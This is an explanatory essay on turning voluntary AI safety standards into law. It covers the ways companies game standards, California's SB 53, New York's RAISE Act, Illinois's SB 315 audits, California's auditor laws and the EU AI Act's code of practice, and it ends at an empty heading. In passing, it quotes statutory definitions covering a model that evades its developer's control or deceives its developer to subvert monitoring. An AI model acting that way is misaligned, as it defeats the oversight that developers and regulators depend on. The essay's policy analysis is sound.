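# Making a voluntary AI safety standard mandatory: legal backing, enforcement and the gaming of standards

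## What a safety standard is and what it means to game one

A safety standard is a written statement of what a developer must do or achieve to keep a product safe enough. Lifts, medicines, aircraft and electrical plugs have them. Safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent, and companies wrote many of the first ones themselves. Developers of frontier models published safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and reducing severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually define them by the computing power used in training. These frameworks were voluntary standards, which a company could adopt, change or drop without legal penalty. Since 2025 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have begun to give such standards the force of law.

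A company that faces a penalty for breaking a standard can serve the standard's purpose, or it can game the standard, which means meeting its wording or passing its test while defeating that purpose. Companies gamed tax, accounting and product rules long before anyone regulated AI. People still dispute whether legal force reduces gaming or mostly changes the form it takes.

### Who writes, who checks, and what follows a breach

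The word "mandatory" covers three separate questions: who writes the standard, who checks whether companies comply, and what happens to a company that does not. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a chapter of expert advice on hazardous industries, defines a regulator as the part of government that issues binding commands, checks whether firms obey them and imposes consequences on those that do not. This definition gives all three jobs to government, but in practice different bodies often do them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, writes standards for industries around the world but does not certify anyone against them, as its *Conformity assessment* page explains.

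Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, according to *Conformity Assessment*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it includes testing, inspection and certification. A manufacturer checking its own product is a first party, a buyer is a second party, and an independent body is a third party. Only third parties issue certification, according to the Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, and accreditation means that an outside body has attested that a laboratory or certifier is competent. An audit is a systematic check of a company's records and conduct against a standard. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the company nor the regulator.

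Standards bodies deliberately separate writing a standard from checking conformity with it. Drafting rules circulated by ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, contain a "neutrality principle", which requires authors to word a standard so that a first, second or third party could assess conformity with it. A standard drafted this way does not specify whether the company assesses itself, so a law or a contract has to.

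Suppose an AI company pledges on its website to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release. The company wrote this rule and decides whether its tests were good enough. If it skips the tests, it risks some embarrassment, and it can delete the pledge.

Suppose a law fines any developer that breaks its published testing pledge. The pledge now has legal backing, meaning that a legal rule attaches a consequence to meeting or breaking it, but the developer still chooses what the pledge says. If no official has the staff or the power to inspect test records, the developer can be fined only if a leak, a lawsuit or a confession reveals the breach.

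The rule is enforced when somebody checks compliance and imposes the consequence. A regulator might receive the test results before each release, rerun a sample of the tests, and fine the developer or delay the launch if the work is missing. Even then, the company may have written the standard itself, so the regulator could be strictly enforcing a weak standard.

Cooperation with government can be mistaken for enforcement. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes the two in discussing an American executive order under which developers may give agencies early access to their models. According to the paper, such review exchanges information, but accountability also requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to compare conduct with commitments. Many advocates of binding law would accept this distinction but reject the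 organisation's preferred remedy, independent industry self-regulation.

### Actions, results and management

The National Academies sort regulatory commands by whether they prescribe means or ends, and by whether they target one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. For AI, the useful distinction is whether a standard prescribes an action, a measured result or a management process.

An action standard would turn the invented rule into something like "run this named set of 500 questions on every model". Inspectors can easily verify this, but the action is only indirectly related to safety, and a company gets full credit even if it does it badly, say by testing a model with half its tools switched off. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules with broad principles for frontier AI and warn that specific rules become outdated quickly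 and encourage box-ticking.

A result standard would set an outcome, such as no model answering more than five per cent of those questions correctly. Its appeal is that developers can choose how to meet it. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, describes the drawbacks in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Firms "teach to the test", passing in whatever way suits them best, even if it does little for the public. Regulators also tend to measure one goal and neglect related ones. American child-resistant medicine bottles met their standard but were so hard for adults to open that many people left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning children. Regulators took years to write a test that covered adults too.

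Result standards also vary in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) gives two versions of a railway rule. One requires that vegetation beside the track not become a fire hazard or block the view, and the other that it stay at least three feet away. An inspector can check the second with a tape measure but needs judgement to apply the first. The paper also distinguishes standards based on measurement, such as a monitor in a chimney, from those based on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. Testing an AI model before release is closer to the simulation, because the test has to predict what millions of users will later get the model to do.

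A management standard requires the developer to follow a process: identify each model's dangerous capabilities, plan how to reduce them, carry out the plan, keep records and revise the plan. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend this approach for AI because the technology varies too much, and changes too fast, for a regulator to prescribe designs or tests for all of it. They cite American cases in which planning requirements preceded lower toxic pollution and less foodborne illness. But they concede that, without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and write pro forma plans, so somebody must audit the work. The National Academies add that an agency may lack the expertise to judge a plan written for one particular firm.

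Some laws skip detailed standards and impose a general duty, such as "do not release a model that causes a catastrophe". A duty this short leaves little to game. But the penalty comes only after the harm, so it may not deter a firm that expects no accident or expects bankruptcy to limit what it pays.

AI standards focus heavily on governance and are vague about technical detail. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) contrasts them with a European specification for diagnostic tests for conditions like HIV, which fixes the number of experiments, who administers the test, which measurements to record and what score counts as a pass. Engineers can check conventional software component by component but cannot yet do this with most machine-learning systems, and Pouget and Zuhdi see this as one reason AI standards are written as they are. *Frontier AI Auditing*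 (2026) still found few substantive standards in existing regulation for an auditor to use, and found that the rules mostly require companies to have some kind of safety and security policy. An auditor who can check only whether a company has a policy and followed it will pass a company that followed a bad policy.

### Seven ways to game a standard

The same invented rule can serve to illustrate the main forms of gaming.

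| Form of gaming | Example |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard vaguely | The developer promises "appropriate testing", so that no amount of testing could fall short. |
| Rewriting it when it binds | With tests unfinished a week before launch, the developer changes "before release" to "within 90 days of release". |
| Paper compliance | Staff complete a testing report from a template, and the model goes out on the planned date whatever the report contains. |
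| Optimising for the test | Engineers train the model to refuse the questions in the known test set, though it still answers them in other words. |
| Choosing a lenient auditor | The developer approaches four testing firms and hires the one that has never failed a client. |
| Staying outside the definitions or thresholds | The developer opens the model to ten million people and calls it a "research preview", which the rule does not count as a release. |
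| Withholding or redacting the evidence | The developer publishes its test report with the failed tests blacked out as trade secrets. |

These tricks depend on different powers. Only a company that drafts the standard can write it vaguely or rewrite it when it becomes a constraint. Giving the drafting to somebody else prevents the company from doing either directly, though it can still lobby. A company can pick a lenient auditor only if it is allowed to choose its auditor. Paper compliance and staying outside the definitions require neither power, so both remain possible when government writes the rule and sets the penalty.

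*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators to describe how companies stay outside legal definitions. British company law in the 1980s required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. A would take half the shares and its bank the other half, and each would appoint half the directors, but A's directors would have two votes each. A therefore controlled every decision, but B was not legally a subsidiary, so its debts stayed out of A's accounts.

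Parliament replaced that definition in 1989 with a broader one based on actual dominance. McBarnet reports a wider shift from precise rules that companies can get around to principles about the substance of a transaction. Vague wording can also be used to game a standard, depending on who decides what it means. If a regulator or court decides what "appropriate testing" requires, the phrase gives it broad power over developers. A developer that can decide this for itself has committed to nothing. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles for frontier AI and adding rules over time, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. They acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce.

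The fullest early work on paper compliance concerns corporate compliance programmes. American law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it can show that it has an "effective" internal programme against misconduct. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that companies can easily mimic the outward signs of such a programme, while courts struggle to tell whether it works, especially after the event. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore reduce its liability by adopting codes and training courses. Krawiec argued that this also harms honest firms, because they must add the same expensive trappings or risk harsher treatment when something goes wrong. She did not claim that most managers act in bad faith.

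AI developers produce comparable documents, such as model cards, which briefly describe a model and its test results for the public. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that such documentation is only as reliable as the information a vendor chooses to include. An audit helps if the auditor is competent and can see more than the vendor published. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against giving companies a broad shield from lawsuits in return for "shallow audits by unqualified auditors". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) similarly warns that internal audits can lead to "audit washing", in which the public gets assurances that nobody outside the company can verify.

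Legal consequences can lead companies to game a standard. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel consumption in laboratory tests. After that, standards and national taxes rewarded low figures. The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* summarises a study that compared laboratory ratings with the on-road fuel use of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. The gap between the two widened sharply when the policies changed. A voluntary pledge with no financial consequences gives a company less reason to cheat on the test, but also less reason to improve the product.

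### Gaming, violation and honest disagreement

A developer that releases a model without the required tests, or invents the results, is violating the rule rather than gaming it. Some cases involve both. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the American laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, as a gamed product would, but they did so with illegal hidden software, so the case also counts as fraud.

McBarnet calls gaming by legal argument "creative compliance" and stresses that whether a scheme is lawful is undecided until it wins or loses in court. Many schemes succeed because nobody contests them. An agency can fine a company that ignored a rule, but when a company claims to have followed the rule, the agency must first win the argument about what it means. Even a company that loses that argument usually escapes the stigma of fraud. Larger fines alone do little to address these problems.

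People also break the letter of a rule while believing they are following its purpose. Meers and colleagues (2023), in *Complying with the spirit of the law*, found this among people in the United Kingdom who broke lockdown restrictions in 2020, and call it "creative non-compliance". An AI developer might similarly skip a required test on a trivially altered model. That would be a violation, though perhaps a harmless one. It is the opposite of gaming, in which a developer follows the letter of a standard but defeats its purpose.

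Competent people could also disagree in good faith about what a standard requires, such as whether a tested model becomes a new "model" that needs testing again after a small amount of further training. An outsider cannot see a company's motive, but can see whether it disclosed its reading of the rule beforehand, whether it keeps to that reading when doing so becomes expensive, and whether the untested change could plausibly have added a dangerous capability. A company that first offers its interpretation in launch week invites suspicion, though the timing alone proves nothing.

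### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The texts of laws show who writes the standard, what a regulator may inspect and what penalties a breach can bring, but not whether anyone uses those powers. Economic theory can work out when a company gains more by pretending to comply than by complying, but its conclusions depend on what it assumes about penalties and the chance of detection.

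Field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign inspections or auditing arrangements and compare the results, come closest to isolating a cause, but they usually cover one industry in one place. Statistical studies cover more firms over more years but have to rule out other explanations, such as cleaner companies being more likely to volunteer for a standard. To detect gaming, either method needs a measure that the company does not control. The Dutch drivers' fuel records provided one for cars. For AI, it would have to be some independent record of what models do in use, which researchers could compare with the developers' own test results.

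Histories of other industries can cover decades of a standard's drafting, scandals and repair. They overrepresent the scandals, because gaming that nobody exposed goes unrecorded. The record of AI companies is the most directly relevant, but binding rules for them are very new, and much of the evidence comes from documents the companies wrote about themselves.

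## Laws that bind an AI company to its own safety plan

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The states prescribe the topics, but each company writes its own commitments and risks a fine if it breaks them. This is close to the earlier hypothetical example of a testing pledge backed by fines.

### Who has to comply in California

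Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. People usually call it SB 53, after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties, including the framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

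These definitions block some obvious ways of avoiding the law. A developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages, because later fine-tuning counts toward it. Putting the model in a small subsidiary does not help either, because the revenue test includes every affiliate under common control, "directly or indirectly". Calling a public launch a "research preview" should also fail, because under SB 53 a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to outsiders for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

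However, a well-funded start-up with little revenue doesn't have to have a framework, no matter how capable its model is. The law doesn't apply at all to a developer that learns to build a dangerous model with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

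The law also addresses only a narrow range of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helped defraud a million people one at a time would probably fall outside this definition.

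### Writing the framework, and rewriting it

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The company therefore cannot leave out an awkward subject, but it only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. It could apparently satisfy the text by writing that it consults outside assessors whenever it considers this useful.

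The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The duty to comply is the main change from the voluntary period. It lets the state bring a case against a developer that breaks its commitments, and makes it riskier, in some cases, to comply only on paper. If a framework promises that managers will review test results before deciding on a release, a company that fixed the date months earlier and ignored the results has arguably broken that promise. The legal risk is much lower for a company that promised only "appropriate testing."

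The company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It need not announce the change in advance, and no official approves the change or judges the justification. The invented developer that rewrote "before release" as "within 90 days of release" a week before launch could release its model on schedule and publish the change and its reasons three weeks after the release. SB 53 therefore lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes material changes. The law does not define "material", so the company makes the first judgement about whether a change must be published. It also does not specify which version binds the company during the 30 days, though the state could argue that the published one does.

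### Reports, honesty and incidents

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third parties took part. These rules stop a developer from releasing a model without describing its testing, but they don't regulate the quality of the tests, which the developer chooses. For example, an engineer could train the model on the test questions and still report excellent results.

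A template report might also break SB 53's rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. This rule is one of the stricter parts of the law because it applies whatever the company chose to promise. A report describing tests that nobody ran would be unlawful even under the vaguest framework. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the state would have to contest the company's explanation as well as the statement.

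Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the originals for five years. Requiring them to keep the originals discourages companies from destroying inconvenient evidence, and a lawsuit could force them to produce the originals. But nobody routinely compares the originals with the published versions, so excessive redaction may go unnoticed.

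A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These deadlines prevent indefinite silence, but only about incidents that meet a narrow definition. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. SB 53 would not require a company to report the theft of its best model if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone with it. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer is the first to judge.

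The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem in discussing a federal proposal that also uses the phrase "critical safety incident". It cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

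Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they specify themselves. The public does not see these summaries.

### Who can expose a breach, and what it costs

SB 53 sets up no routine inspections, so enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting problems. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a breach or danger. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed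 the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

These rules make it harder to withhold evidence, but "covered employee" means only someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a faked test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

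Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a company that makes several false statements or leaves several models untested might face several penalties. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they face no fine under this clause if they fail to do so.

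A delayed launch could cost a leading developer much more than the $1 million fine, so the fine alone may not be enough to make a company that cares only about money finish its tests before launching. However, a public lawsuit could also drive away customers and staff.

### What New York and Illinois changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, made the act similar to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version lowered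 the fines and dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), but developers do not need a framework or an audit until a year later.

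| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
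| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |

All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same 30-day rule for changing a framework, but differences in their wording could still matter. In the amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which gives the state a better argument against an empty promise. In both New York and Illinois, the reporting period can start when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by delaying its own formal finding.

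New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers pay for the office. It can write rules to implement the act and can consider new reporting requirements. If companies submit vague frameworks, it could presumably define what "in detail" means. SB 53 contains no comparable general power. A large developer that wants its own schedule for internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement in New York, but only has to notify the state in California.

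### The Illinois audit

SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's framework, transparency, honesty and redaction rules. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

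The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, assesses the developer's internal controls, and explains the audit method. The lead auditor signs the report.

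An honest auditor with this access can detect several kinds of gaming that outsiders would miss, such as a testing report that staff filled in without testing, or a redaction that hides a failed test rather than a trade secret. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor. SB 315 does not stop the developer from interviewing several firms and hiring the most lenient, or from dismissing one for being too strict. Even if the fee does not depend on this year's result, the auditor still has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired next year.

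A developer can withhold part of the audit from the officials who would act on it, if it can justify each redaction. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If these officials ask for access, SB 315 entitles them only to a version "with redactions".

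A developer can be penalized for failing to commission an audit. An unfavorable audit does not automatically lead to a penalty, but the Attorney General could use the findings to sue the developer for breaking its own framework.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or fail to follow appropriate standards.

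*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, calls the bill a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments. The text expressly states that developers need not engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. An organisation applying for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which the agency weighs in its decision. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, but the legislature dropped the commission.

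Developers might still buy these audits for use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A favourable report could therefore help a defendant, but SB 813 does not create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it followed a named standard. The lack of a safe harbour limits the value of a superficial audit.

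The companion law, AB 1405, restricts who may sell audits, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 uses "covered AI audit" to mean a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence, anyone can report their misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register.

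This makes it harder to hire a sham auditor, but a developer can still choose the most lenient auditor on the register, or hire none at all. The legislature also weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only "while participating in the audit". An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterwards therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

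### Why bind companies to their own promises?

The main argument for this design is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state legislature cited in passing SB 53, first set out this approach and called it "trust but verify".

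*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Under SB 53, a company can replace an obsolete test in weeks, whereas a legislature might take years to change one written into law. Politically, the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law. As CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes, the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed.

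The statutes apply "trust but verify" unevenly, relying much more on trust than on verification. California receives reports and can sue, but SB 53 does not give any agency the job of rerunning tests or visiting laboratories. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

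A more basic objection is that holding companies to their own plans rewards modest and vague promises. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that scores above 20 per cent on a named biological weapons test, and another promises to "take biological risks into account". Both then release models that score 25 per cent. The first has broken its framework and can be fined, while the second has probably complied. The first developer therefore has an incentive to replace its threshold with similarly vague wording.

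Many frameworks were already weak before California's SB 53 allowed fines for breaking them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against its own criteria and compared the median with a ceiling based on the best practice among the companies. The median was 20 per cent on risk governance, against a ceiling of 75 per cent. It was 16 per cent against 47 on identifying risks, and 17 against 39 on analysing and evaluating them. Some commitments had also weakened over time without clear justification. These scores predate SB 53's duties, so they are not evidence that legal liability made promises vaguer. They do suggest that a law binding companies to what they had already written would require little of many of them.

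*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* is by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards. ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments within two years, with no external standard to stop them. It accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them".

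Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a company now has to explain publicly any material weakening of its framework, and that customers, journalists and legislators can compare companies' frameworks. This could discourage companies from weakening strong promises, but also from making them in the first place. Reading the laws is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

### What can an auditor audit against?

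An audit of whether a company followed its own framework is only as strict as the framework's promises. An Illinois developer's framework might read: "We test each model for biological risks before deployment, and senior leadership decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable." An auditor can check whether the tests took place before deployment, whether leadership made and recorded a decision, and whether the published summary matches the raw results. If the results were alarming and leadership accepted the risk anyway, the company would still have followed its framework. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but that requirement governs how the auditor works and does not set a maximum level of risk for the model.

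*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more ambitious audit. The auditor would verify the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Auditors could define their own measures instead of only checking the tests the company selected. They would have access to staff, governance records, training processes and the inner workings of models. Such an auditor could report both that the Illinois developer had followed its framework and that the framework was much weaker than its competitors'.

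The paper describes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. SB 315 does not specify a level. Its access rule might support a thorough audit, but a fairly shallow audit might also comply.

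Illinois requires one audit a year, but the paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. It recommends reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with continuous automated monitoring. It also calls for standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. California's registration and designation schemes provide some of that oversight. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from demand for audits.

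An auditor needs something to measure a company against, and the paper treats a "meaningful set of safety and security standards" as a precondition for auditing. The state laws allow for such standards in one way, by requiring every framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A developer that commits to a specific outside standard has to comply with it, and an Illinois auditor can check the company against a text that the company did not write. But the developer decides whether to commit, and it can later withdraw the commitment by publishing a justification within 30 days.

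## Laws that apply a standard written by others

State laws on self-written plans let each developer decide whether to adopt an outside standard. Other laws, and several proposals from 2026, attach consequences to outside standards.

### The European Union's duty and its code

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, to uses with little or no risk. Frontier developers face a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties briefly, without naming the tests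 or setting an acceptable level of risk.

A code of practice supplies some of the detail. Companies may sign it to show how they meet a more general duty. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and assess their models for four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

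A signatory still defines its own tiers of dangerous capability and decides how much remaining risk to accept, much as under California's SB 53. But the code makes some kinds of gaming harder. The framework has to be "state of the art", so the AI Office has grounds to object if a company weakens its framework well below its competitors' practice. The AI Office normally sees the framework unredacted, while Illinois officials may receive only a redacted audit report. Signatories must also usually bring in independent evaluators, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they search and find nobody qualified.

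### What a signature is worth

Signing the EU AI Act's code of practice gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. It carries a presumption of conformity, which means that a product that meets the standard is treated as meeting the legal duty until someone shows otherwise. The Act lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

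Suppose the Commission suspects that a developer did too little to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. If a harmonised standard prescribed the tests and the developer ran them, the Commission would have to show why they were not enough. If the developer had instead signed and followed the code, it could offer its testing as evidence, but the Commission could still find the testing inadequate. One advantage of the code's weaker protection is that a company gains less by satisfying the code's wording while neglecting its purpose.

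In return for signing, companies get a more predictable regulator. The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

A company that refuses to sign the code has the same duties as one that signs. Unless it follows a harmonised standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the code's, and warn that non-signers may receive more requests for information. Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means how it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Commission will probably use the code to assess even companies that reject it.

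Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion, roughly 3,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for supplying misleading information or refusing it access to a model. In serious cases it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. All these penalties are for breaches of the Act, so a signatory that departs from the code but meets the legal duty another way has not broken the law, though it would have to explain how it complies.

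### Waiting for harmonised standards

In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The request covered topics including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It did not cover general-purpose models, which is why frontier developers got a code instead. A finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the duties the standard covers.

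Following a standard can also change who checks compliance. Providers of most high-risk uses listed in the Act may assess their own conformity. A provider of biometric identification generally needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, but may assess itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full. A weak standard would therefore let the company meet an easy requirement without an independent check.

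The two standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. By October 2025 the first standard, on quality management, had reached public consultation, and the bodies had adopted exceptional procedures to finish the main texts by late 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, so companies would have had to meet them without the standards meant to explain them.

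The EU responded by postponing deadlines through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that older EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. According to the European Commission, the Omnibus also added the Act's ninth ban, which covers systems that generate non-consensual sexual images and applies from December 2026.

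The episode shows a drawback of relying on outside standards. Parliament and the member states changed a date they had set because private committees were slow. Nothing suggests that the committees stalled on purpose, but a company that dislikes a duty can benefit from such a delay without breaking the law or gaming the standard.

### American safe harbours

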